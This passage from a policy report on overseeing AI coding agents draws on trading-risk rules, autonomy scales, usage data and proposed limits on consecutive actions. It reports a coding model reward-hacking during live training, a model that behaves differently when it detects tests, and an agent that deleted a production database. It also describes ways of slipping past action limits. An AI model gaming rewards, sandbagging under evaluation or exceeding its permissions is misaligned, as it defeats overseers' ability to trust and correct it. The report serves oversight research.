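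The SEC justified the rule partly by calculating that a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders per second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if staff took two minutes to notice. The amount at risk is the order rate multiplied by the value of each order and the delay, regardless of the program's intelligence.

The EU's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Before a firm deploys a trading algorithm, it must set limits on the price, value and number of orders, the size of its positions and the number of markets it trades in. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Alerts must come within five seconds of the event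 that triggers them. At Knight's rate, a cap of 10,000 executions would have stopped its program in about seven seconds.

The American rule applies to any broker with access to an exchange, whether a person or a program creates the orders. The European one applies when a computer sets any part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. In its memorandum on the regulation, the European Commission wrote that the risks can arise in "any trading model supported by electronic means". The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, states that a firm is covered even if a trader approves every order, and that the limits apply no matter how small its orders are or how rarely it trades. ESMA does expect firms with highly complex algorithms to test more.

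In the briefing, ESMA wants limits on both a large order and the small orders a program splits it into, because each small order can look normal even when the total is absurd. Similarly, a limit on how many records an agent may delete per command does little if the agent can run the command a thousand times. ESMA also distinguishes a warning that a trader may override from a hard block that the trader can't remove alone. Approval settings on a programmer's own laptop usually resemble the warning, because the programmer can switch them off.

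These rules don't prevent every failure. Knight was breaking Rule 15c3-5 when it lost the money, and the SEC (2013) made it pay $12 million, the first penalty under the rule. The European regulation was in force when a flash crash, a sudden and brief collapse in prices, hit Nordic markets in 2022. ESMA's later review found that most firms had built in such controls, but that the controls were not always robust. A regulator that copied these rules for agents would also have to check that companies had connected the limits to a mechanism that can stop the agent.

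### Why users' computers are harder to control than exchanges

Every trading order has to pass through a broker and an exchange, so limits can be placed at a few points that cover all orders. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), an exchange can also cancel a member's unexecuted orders if they are erroneous duplicates, and revoke completed trades if certain of its own systems malfunction. There is no such gateway between an agent and the laptop it runs on. If the agent uses an open-weight model that the user has downloaded, there may be no outside company that knows it is running.

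The nearest equivalent is the server that runs a hosted model. If Cursor stopped serving Composer, every agent that depends on it would stop after its current step. A command that had already started, such as a deletion, would keep running. Stopping thousands of agents halfway through their tasks could also leave broken software behind. The European trading rules address a similar problem by requiring firms to be able to shut a system down without disrupting the market.

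Commands are also harder to measure than orders. An order has a price and a quantity, which a simple program can compare with a limit. Deletion commands of the same length can remove one temporary file or a whole drive. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so the harm came from repetition, and a limit on the rate would have prevented most of it. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a single request, which even a limit of one request per hour would have allowed.

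Rate limits are therefore useful against harms that accumulate over many actions, such as sending emails, making purchases or changing many customer records. When a single action could be disastrous, a company has to restrict permissions or make the action reversible. It can often do this through a service the agent depends on, such as a payment processor or a hosting company, which receives requests in a fixed format and can delay or refuse them. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is one such control, and it works the same way for every model.

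### Expected incidents

Scale of use can be treated much like speed. If agents take $N$ actions a day and each has a probability $p$ of causing a serious error, the expected number of serious errors is $Np$ a day. If a serious error costs $s$ on average, the expected harm is

$$H = N p s$$

In a hypothetical case, a popular coding model takes 20 million actions a day and makes one serious error per 10 million, while a frontier model with few users takes 40,000 actions a day and makes one per 100 million.

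| | Popular coding model | Frontier model with few users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 20 million | 40,000 |
| Serious errors | 1 per 10 million actions | 1 per 100 million actions |
| Expected serious errors per day | 2 | 0.0004 |
| Average time between errors | 12 hours | About 7 years |

The coding model causes 5,000 times as many serious errors as the frontier model, because its rate of serious errors is ten times as high and it is used 500 times as much. The frontier model's expected harm is greater only if its errors are, on average, more than 5,000 times as severe.

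Twenty million actions a day is plausible. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with Composer in each round of live training, and a round takes about five hours. If a round contained two billion tokens and an action used 1,000, Composer would take nearly 10 million actions a day. The true number of tokens per action could be quite different, so this is only a rough estimate.

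The case strengthens the argument for overseeing agents by how companies deploy them, since a regulator who looked only at the frontier model would miss practically every incident. It also shows that better models may not mean fewer incidents. Jackson and colleagues mention that coding models face 10- to 100-fold increases in use. If a model became ten times as reliable while its use grew a hundredfold, serious errors would still increase tenfold.

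But errors could differ in severity by a factor of 5,000 or more, which helps the argument for concentrating on the most capable models. Suppose each of the coding model's errors costs $20,000 in lost work, for an expected harm of $40,000 a day. If the frontier model's rare error caused $1 billion of damage, the amount in California's definition of catastrophic risk, its expected harm would be $400,000 a day, ten times as much. Whether such an error is realistic depends on the model's abilities and on what it can access.

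The two models would also need different oversight even if their expected harm were equal. An error that happens twice a day gives the developer plenty of evidence to find the cause, fix it and check whether the error becomes less frequent. Insurance could plausibly cover the losses. The developer can't learn this way from a disaster that happens once in seven years, so it has to look for the dangerous ability or permission beforehand.

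For a single customer, total use matters much less. A bank whose agents take 4,000 of the coding model's 20 million daily actions can expect 0.0004 serious errors a day, the same number expected across all the frontier model's users. The bank might reasonably accept this risk, while a regulator, who has to consider everyone's losses, might reasonably decide that the product needs more monitoring. The EU's criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk include its number of users, which fits the regulator's position better than the bank's.

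### How many actions it takes to measure an error rate

These calculations require an error rate, and developers rarely publish one. It is also hard to measure before release. If a tester observes $n$ independent actions without a serious error, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

A tester would need to observe about 30 million actions without a serious error to show that a model makes fewer than one per 10 million actions. At 33 actions per task, that is more than 900,000 tasks, and each would need a realistic environment in which a serious error could happen.

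The popular coding model would take that many actions in a day and a half of ordinary use. The frontier model would need 300 million actions to support its claimed rate, which would take over 20 years at 40,000 a day. Someone deciding about a new model with few users should therefore be suspicious of a very low error rate, which probably comes from the model's general reputation or a much smaller test.

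Monitoring can provide the missing evidence for a popular product, but only if someone records the errors. Users may not report a lost file, and a leaked password can go unnoticed for months. A developer that counts only complaints will underestimate $p$. Past use is also a poor guide if customers have since given the agent new permissions or the developer has changed the model.

### When one update reaches every user

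The expected number of incidents doesn't show whether they come one at a time or all at once. Take a product with 10,000 customers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing data on any given day. If the losses are independent, about one customer loses data each day, and a day with more than ten losses would be extremely rare. Now suppose the only cause is a faulty update that hits everyone, with the same 1 in 10,000 chance per day. The average is still one loss a day, but all 10,000 customers lose their data together, about once every 27 years on average.

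Failures like this are correlated, meaning one customer's failure makes another's more likely. They are worse than the average indicates because many customers need help at once. A hosting company can restore one deleted database by hand, as Railway did for PocketOS, but probably not thousands in an afternoon. Customers may also depend on each other. If an agent breaks a payment company's software and a shop's ordering system on the same day, the shop can't take payments over the phone instead.

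Agents that run on the same model are prone to correlated failures because they share parameters. Hidden instructions that hijack one copy will often work on others with similar tools. A shared harness can also cause correlated failures. Cursor's Windows deletion bug affected users of both Composer and Claude Opus, so choosing another model would not have protected them. A fault in a frontier model could spread further than one in a specialized model, since many companies build products on frontier models.

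The usual precaution is to release an update to a small group first. If 1% of the 10,000 customers get the faulty update and someone notices in time, 100 lose data instead of all of them. Knight had also installed its new code in stages over several days, but this didn't reveal the fault because the orders that triggered it arrived only on 1 August. A gradual release catches problems that show up quickly in the small group's normal work, but may miss one that depends on a date, a rare command or an attacker.

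Reverting to the previous version is another standard precaution, but at Knight it made things worse. An agent's previous model might be incompatible with tools or permissions that have since changed. Developers should therefore test reverting to an older version before they need to do it.

### Retraining on live use

Cursor has updated Composer far more often than most companies update software. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a process they call real-time RL (reinforcement learning on real use). Cursor releases a version of the model, records how users respond and converts their responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's parameters and runs tests, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

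Cursor had a good reason to rely on live use, which avoids the need to simulate users. It can simulate a computer fairly accurately, but simulating the person who uses it is much harder. In a comparison on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they may add up if a company can repeat them several times a day.

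The method also produced reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits had begun to fall sharply, and it changed the reward.

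Live training changed the agent's behavior in two ways the developer had not intended. Neither was dangerous, and an agent that asks before a risky edit may even sound safer. But these changes matter for oversight because another unintended change could raise the risk without anyone altering a permission. While training Composer 2, for example, Cursor saw the model start using only the terminal. If a live update had the same effect, the agent would run many more commands with the user's full rights under the same permission list.

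Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when the model fails to help them. That is convincing for a broken tool call, but less so for a security flaw that the user doesn't see, since the flawed edit can stay in the code and count as a success. Most of the feedback also arrives within an hour of the edit, while a security flaw may take months to cause harm.

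A single test before release becomes less informative to a regulator with each update to such a product. At one version every five hours, a three-week outside evaluation would end about 100 versions after the one it examined. Five hours is the fastest pace Cursor reported, and the published results concern Composer 1.5, so Composer 2.5 may change more slowly. Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions tailored to particular organizations. Tailoring would make one update less likely to affect every customer, but it would leave a regulator with many more versions to test.

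A test may not predict how a model will behave in use, even for the version tested. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect a simulated environment and then behaves differently. Evaluators usually test models in simulated environments too.

Some test results stay valid longer than others. A few hours of training on coding sessions are unlikely to teach a model much about chemistry, so the results of a chemistry test on the first version probably remain valid for months. Results on how often the agent asks for permission, which tools it prefers or whether it resists hidden instructions could become outdated within days.

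Frequent releases also give faults more chances to get through. If each release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying a serious fault past the tests, the probability of at least one in a year of five-hour releases would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1752} \approx 0.83$$

With four releases a year, it would be 0.4%. The comparison is unfair to Cursor, because a small update is probably less risky than a large one and the company can replace a bad version within hours. But a product that takes 20 million actions a day would take more than 4 million in five hours.

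European trading law again offers a partial model. Firms must record every material change to their software and have a designated person review it beforehand, with larger changes reviewed in more depth. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

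That warning applies to checks for "significant regressions". If each new version is allowed to score up to 0.5% worse than the one before, the score could drop by about 15% in a week without any version failing a check. A developer can prevent this by comparing every version with the last fully tested one. The comparison should also include tests of destructive commands and prompt injection, because the agent could become easier to hijack while its score on a coding benchmark stayed level.

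## Grading how autonomously the agent acts

Two companies can give the same agent the same permissions and still supervise it very differently. At one, a programmer reads every command before it runs, while at the other, the programmer types a request, leaves and comes back to a finished change. Researchers describe this difference with autonomy levels, but they don't all grade the same thing, so one agent can get quite different grades on two scales.

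### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. It bases its levels on what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
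| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and works |
| L4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or proposes a consequential action |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off switch |

One example illustrates that autonomy is a design choice. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, so its capability does not change. At L1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes articles. At L2, the user edits the agent's plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis. The L3 agent asks which areas of the literature to explore further. The L4 agent asks for passwords and a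 quick confirmation of the report's format, and the L5 agent just delivers the report.

Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy. A weak agent that works alone on a hard task will often fail. But a company can still let it try, so the settings determine how much autonomy the agent gets, and capability limits how much of it is useful.

### A scale based on what the system can do alone

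*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the car industry's levels of automated driving. The adapted levels describe how much a system can do without direction from its principal, the person or group it acts for.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A.0 | Nothing except what the principal dictates |
| A.1 | One automated task, with everything else under direct oversight |
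| A.2 | A range of tasks, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control |
| A.3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions |
| A.4 | All tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
| A.5 | All tasks, without oversight or control |

They grade Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. A Waymo self-driving car gets A.4. They think oversight should get stricter as autonomy rises, from periodic review at A.1 to continuous monitoring, with a way to override the system, at A.4.

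### One coding agent on both scales

The Composer 2.5 agent on the programmer's laptop can run with approval required for every step or in automatic mode. Neither paper grades Composer, so the grades for both modes have to come from the definitions.

When every step needs approval, L2 seems the best match, because the user can also edit the same files at any time. L1 doesn't fit well, since the agent does most of the planning. Although L4 is named "approver", an L4 agent asks only about obstacles and consequential actions, and Feng and colleagues write that even a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. In automatic mode the agent is at L4, not L5, because the user can still send it messages and change its course.

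Composer's grade on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale depends on how literally one takes the word "can" in the definitions. On a literal reading, Composer is A.3 whether or not the harness waits for approval, because it can do most coding tasks alone. A grader who gives more weight to the supervision in the definitions might choose A.2 with approvals and A.4 without them.

| Agent and mode | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
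|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5, approval of every step | L2 | A.3 (or A.2) |
| Composer 2.5, automatic mode | L4 | A.3 (or A.4) |
| A weak model, automatic mode | L4 | A.1 or A.2 |

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, treats A.3 as equivalent to L2. This equivalence holds for Composer with approvals but not in automatic mode.

The scales disagree most about a weak model. If a company leaves a small coding model running unattended although it can reliably do only a few simple tasks, Feng and colleagues' levels give it a high grade because nobody is involved. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's give it a low one, A.2, because it can do little by itself. Their definition of A.2 does require an engaged principal, so the company is misusing the system, but a regulator who saw only the grade would not learn that nobody was supervising the model. Feng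 and colleagues' scale is therefore safer for deciding how much supervision an agent needs in use, provided the grader checks the actual settings.

### Inspecting the agent's code

One way to find those settings is to read the software around the model. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. They chose five for their popularity and five that they considered significant for other reasons. Three researchers scored each application on five attributes without running it.

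Much of the scoring relied on specific lines of code. One AutoGen setting, for example, determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only to decide when to stop, or never. Another determines whether the agent's code runs inside a container. The table gives the number of applications at each level of autonomy. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between the raters, with 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

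| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the agent can take | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment it works in | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Limits on how long agents interact | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Visibility of what it does | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Most of these applications could run arbitrary code without human approval, though all of them kept some record of their actions. Developers mostly kept the framework's default settings, so a safer default could affect many products at once, but one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that keeps an agent's code inside a container. Overall agreement was 0.64, which is decent for a first attempt.

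The raters agreed least about what actions an agent could take, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. This is another reason to base a permission list on the actual installation rather than the code.

Code inspection is less expensive and safer than running the agent. But it requires access to the code, and Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 products they studied were fully closed. Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't capture how users and agents interact. Cihon and colleagues list this among their method's limits, and ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suspect the answer depends on which actions need approval.

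Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives a little help, such as approving or rejecting actions, and then more in each round until the agent reaches it. The least help the agent needs to reach that rate determines its autonomy level.

This test would measure how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much it gets. Suppose the required success rate is 80% and an agent that never asks for help succeeds on 60% of tasks. The test would place it below L5 because it fails too often, even if its owner runs it without supervision. The result is more useful as advice on the highest level at which a company should run the agent.

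### Usage logs

A developer that runs its own product can measure what users do with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses interactive sessions from Claude Code and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API through which other companies use Anthropic's models. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data, so a Claude model classified it.

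The median Claude Code turn, meaning the time the agent works on its own before stopping, is about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth and didn't jump with each new model, so better models probably don't explain all of it. This is some of the best evidence that autonomy in use can change separately from capability.

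Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

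That is plausible, but the most experienced users are unusual. The comparison of automatic approval covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing than others to trust an agent from the start. Anthropic adds that they may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

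The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the common reasons was to stop a dangerous action, although some corrections may have done so. Watching works well when an agent gradually goes off course, but it probably would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

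In the broader API sample, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with some kind of safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, perhaps because people can't check every step of a long job.

Even at a rate of 0.8%, the sample contains about 8,000 irreversible actions. At the same rate, the popular coding model in the earlier example, which takes 20 million actions a day, would take 160,000 irreversible ones. Most would be intended and harmless, but nobody could reverse the bad ones.

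Anthropic acknowledges several limits in its data. The logs cover only its own models, and Claude tended to overestimate human involvement when it classified the calls. The company often couldn't tell a real action from a security test. It also couldn't link API calls into sessions, so it had to judge each one separately. At PocketOS, this kind of log would have shown an agent reading a file and later sending a request to a hosting company as separate calls, although the danger came from the two together.

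No comparable figures are available for Composer or the SWE models. Cursor already records how users respond to Composer for its live training, so it could probably easily calculate the share of sessions with automatic approval. A regulator or large customer could reasonably ask for that figure.

### Surveys of the tools agents connect to

Outsiders can study the tools developers publish, even without access to a company's logs. Stein (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026) collected 177,436 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to files, websites and other software. The tools date from November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools for perception (such as searching a database), reasoning (such as a calculator) and action (changing something outside the agent). Human experts agreed with its choices 81% of the time.

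Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a whole browser or computer, rose from 41% to 50%. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads of servers (packages of tools). Payments were a small area but grew fast, from 47 servers able to make them in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

These figures are consistent with Anthropic's 0.8%. Editing a file is an action, but it is usually reversible. Stein suggests that future surveys should grade actions by reversibility, which would make the two kinds of data easier to compare.

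The survey measures coding agents' tool use poorly. It counts downloads, but people may never use the tools they download. Download figures exist for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and the survey counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool in it. It also leaves out tools built into a product. Composer's terminal, the tool behind the worst reported deletions, comes with Cursor's harness, so the survey would not count it.

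Stein's survey measures what agents could do. He doesn't claim to measure autonomy, which he says depends on how someone configures the system rather than on its tools. An agent with a payment tool, for example, might ask for approval before every payment or never ask. The survey is therefore more useful for spotting a new kind of risk early, such as a rise in payment tools, than for grading any one product.

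### What developers disclose

A company that wants to grade an agent before buying it has to rely mostly on the developer's documents. Staufer and colleagues checked how much information those documents contain. They recorded 45 facts about each of 30 products as of 31 December 2025, using public information and corrections from the developers, but did not test the products.

| Type of product | Number | Typical autonomy | Safety facts with no public information |
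|---|---|---|---|
| Chat products with tools | 12 | L1–L3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | L1–L2 while a user sets them up, often L3–L5 afterwards | 66% |

Of 240 safety entries, 135 had no public information. Only four products had a system card (a developer's report on safety tests) for the agent itself rather than just the underlying model. 23 of the 30 products had no information on outside testing. Four products that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them.

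The developers of the most autonomous products therefore tended to disclose the least about safety. This may have more to do with the type of company than with autonomy. Large AI laboratories make several of the chat products and already publish safety reports, while business software companies usually treat safety as data security and compliance.

Moonshot, which trained the base model for Composer, tied for last, with public information on one of eight safety topics. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight. The index leaves out agents that can only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, so it is a limited guide to specialized coding products. Missing information doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Fewer than a quarter of the companies replied to the researchers, and only four sent substantive comments.

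*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition with broader criteria, also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The two editions cover different products, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved, but a buyer had much the same difficulty with both.

### Levels that change after release

A developer may ship an agent at L2 and find that many customers run it at L4. Claude Code's defaults and its users' habits differ in this way. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's decision, which is a fairer description of the highest level a product allows than of the level in use. They suggest certifying a maximum level for each agent and issuing a new certificate when its tools or environment change. Turning on automatic approval changes neither, so the original certificate would have to allow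 for that setting.

Staufer and colleagues graded the most capable version of each agent that a user could easily set up. This approach is cautious, but it makes products hard to tell apart. If every coding agent has an automatic mode, all of them get at least L4, including one whose customers almost never use that mode.

A company deploying an agent can be more exact because it controls some of the settings. It can grade the mode its staff use and record who can change it. If any programmer can switch off approvals on a laptop, the company should plan for L4, whatever its policy requires. If only an administrator can switch them off, L2 is a reasonable grade.

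The model can also affect the level of autonomy. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Composer asked more questions after live training rewarded it for avoiding risky edits. In both cases the user's involvement changed while the settings stayed the same. Anthropic describes autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product" and concludes that tests before release can't fully describe it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise recommend reassessing each deployment regularly.

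### Products with several levels

One product can operate at several levels of autonomy. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's agent for web tasks, ranges from L2 to L4. HubSpot's Breeze, which automates business tasks, operates at L1 to L3 while a user sets up an agent and at L5 once that agent runs on automatic triggers. Staufer and colleagues warn that users of chat agents may not expect an ordinary request to set off actions with real consequences.

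A single average would hide these differences in autonomy. If an agent answers 99 questions under close supervision and then changes a production database without any, calling it "mostly L2" is accurate but useless. It makes more sense to grade each mode separately, or even each entry on the permission list. File edits might then be at L4 and database changes at L2.

Grading is even harder when agents direct other agents. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications in which one agent consults a person while the agents doing the work do not. The user might feel like a collaborator without knowing what the other agents are doing. The grade should be based on the agent that can change things, even if the user never talks to it.

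### Approval without reading

A person who clicks "accept" without reading the command provides no more oversight than automatic mode, yet the agent would still get a low autonomy grade. Feng and colleagues raise this as an open question, and also ask how to stop a misaligned agent from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They offer no data on how often people approve without reading, and Anthropic's figures show only whether a person was involved, not how carefully that person looked.

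Suppose a user has to approve everything, reads 20% of the requests, and spots 90% of the dangerous commands among those. The user then catches

$$0.20 \times 0.90 = 18\%$$

of all dangerous commands. Another user works at L4, where the harness asks only about commands that look risky. If the harness flags 80% of the dangerous ones and this user reads every request, the share caught is

$$0.80 \times 0.90 = 72\%$$

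These percentages are invented, but they show how an agent with a higher autonomy level could have better oversight. The advantage depends on how many dangerous commands the harness flags. If it flagged only 20%, each user would catch 18%. Feng and colleagues expect it to be hard for an agent to tell reliably which actions are consequential. In the example from Cursor's forum, the deletion was hidden at the end of a long copying command.

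Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. That seems right for most file edits. But when an action is immediate and irreversible, people can intervene only beforehand, so it is still worth requiring approval.

A company can check whether users review the commands they approve. It could record how long users take to accept a command, since half a second is too short to read twenty lines. It could also occasionally insert a harmless command that looks destructive and count how many people accept it. Either measure would be better evidence of supervision than the setting alone.

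### Supervision and stakes

An autonomy level describes how closely someone supervises an agent, not how much damage the agent could do. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and which depends partly on an agent's tools. In their example, an agent that runs all day in the background but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, and probably needs very little oversight. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

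Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's efficacy separately from its autonomy, on a scale from E.0 to E.5 that combines how much the agent can change with how consequential its environment is. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, A.3. But AlphaGo can affect only a game, so its efficacy is E.1, compared with E.3 for Claude.

Their efficacy scale fits coding agents less well. It distinguishes simulated environments, environments where a person carries out the agent's suggestions, and physical ones. An agent that deletes a production database acts without a person's help and touches no physical object, so it falls between the categories. The scale also gives E.3 to an agent with complete control of a simulated environment, which could include a disposable container. Wrecking a container would do far less harm than the agent at PocketOS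 did. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scale preliminary and say that accounting for speed, scale and reversibility might improve it.

For a coding agent, the permission list already contains most of what the efficacy grade leaves out. Composer 2.5 in automatic mode is at L4 both in the container and on the laptop, and the list shows why a mistake on the laptop could be much worse.

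## Proposals to tie legal duties to autonomy

An autonomy grade has no legal effect unless a law attaches duties to it. Some researchers propose laws that would limit how long an agent may act alone, certify how much supervision it gets, or make its developer pay for more of the damage when its user has less control. Each proposal needs a measure of autonomy that a regulator or court can check.

### A limit on consecutive actions

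Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would have developers or deploying companies submit three things to a regulator:

- the action space, meaning every action the agent may take without a person
- the autonomy limit $T$, meaning the largest number of actions it may take in a row before a person has to step in, with an explanation of how the company counts them
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe, such as test results and records of past use

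The regulator would then decide whether the company may deploy the agent. An agent that reached its limit before finishing would stop, or would consult a person and continue under careful supervision. Limits would vary by type of agent, since one that controls physical devices can do more harm than one that mostly produces text and images.

The limit would rise one action at a time. An agent could take $T$ actions in a row only after enough evidence had shown that all sequences of $T-1$ actions carry very low risk. The idea is that one more action changes little about a sequence already known to be very safe. Osogami compares this with training compute, where a regulator might accept models trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP because those trained with $10^{24}$ have proved very safe.

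Osogami is concerned with the risk of human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. Other methods for keeping agents safe define dangerous states of the world and steer the agent away from them, but nobody can list every state that might lead to extinction, or observe the world well enough to recognize one. An agent's actions are much easier to record. Osogami thinks dangerous sequences of actions are more numerous among longer ones, though a longer sequence isn't always more dangerous. His proposal would slow the growth of autonomy, as he intends. He would keep training compute as one component of regulation and calls his proposal a baseline for further research.

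The proposal assumes that developers can exclude every action that is dangerous by itself. If an agent's action space is too open-ended for that, Osogami considers the agent unfit for deployment. Taken literally, this would rule out most coding agents, because they use a terminal, which accepts any command, including one that wipes a drive. A developer could replace the terminal with a list of safe commands, but the agent would then be much less useful.

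For accidents like the one at PocketOS, where a single request deleted the database, the declared action space matters more than a limit on consecutive actions. A regulator who had seen "delete a storage volume" listed there could have asked why the agent needed it. Such a limit, like the cap on repeated executions in European trading law, is better suited to harm that accumulates.

### How much testing the limit would take

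Osogami does not quantify "very low" risk. If $N$ independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. This is the same rule as for error rates, and it follows from setting $(1-p)^N$, the chance of no failures at a failure rate of $p$, to 5%.

A popular product could complete the required three million runs for one value of $T$. The hypothetical coding model that takes 20 million actions a day would complete about 606,000 runs a day at 33 actions each, and would finish in five days. But every increase in $T$ needs new evidence from longer runs. Raising the limit from 33 to 300 one action at a time would take about 133 billion actions, or 18 years at the same rate of use.

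If the regulator let the limit double each time, four rounds of testing would be enough and would take about two and a half months. Osogami's comparison with training compute involves a tenfold step, so he may not object to larger jumps. But larger jumps weaken the argument that the new sequences resemble the ones already tested.

A failure rate of one in a million would also be far too high for the risk that worries Osogami. At 606,000 runs a day, it would mean a failure about every 40 hours. No realistic number of tests could show that a catastrophe such as extinction is rare enough, and testers can't wait for one to happen, so they would have to look for warning signs instead. Osogami also warns that an agent may recognize a test and behave well, or act harmlessly until a preset date. If so, the runs are not independent, and three million runs without a failure are much weaker evidence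 than the formula implies.

The requirement that *all* shorter sequences be safe is even harder to meet. An agent with only ten possible actions at each step has $10^{33}$ possible sequences of 33 steps. Tests cover the few that the agent tends to choose, but an attacker who hijacks the agent may steer it into others.

The method therefore seems better suited to smaller harms than to the ones it was designed for. For example, testers can observe an agent sending hundreds of wrong emails, and a company might tolerate that once in a million runs.

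### Scripts, parallel agents and the action graph

An agent can write a script of a thousand commands and run it as one action. With a limit of 50 actions, it could run 50,000 commands before anyone checked. Osogami lets the company define how to count actions, but suggests counting only those in a designated group, such as calls to outside services and contact with people. Generating a word or updating a plan would not count. He leaves open which actions belong in the group.

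A regulator could require companies to count each effect, such as a deleted file or a sent email. That would make it harder to hide a thousand deletions in one script. However, the harness would have to record what the script does, and many harnesses record only the command that started it.

A simple count also fails when agents work in parallel. A hundred agents with a limit of 50 each can take 5,000 actions before a person has to step in. Osogami proposes counting their actions together in an action graph, which records every agent's actions and how they depend on each other. If the hundred agents shared a limit of 50, at least half of them could not act at all. A graph of $N$ actions would be acceptable once all graphs of $N-1$ actions had proved very safe.

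A central controller could keep this count, and a product like Grok Build already has an obvious place for one. Agents without a central controller would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that affect each other by chance, such as when two companies' agents edit the same public code library.

A user could also get around the limit by clicking "continue" each time the agent stops. With a limit of 50 actions, a 300-action task needs five clicks, which might take less than a minute in total. Osogami asks for careful supervision after the limit, but counting actions doesn't show whether the user is paying attention.

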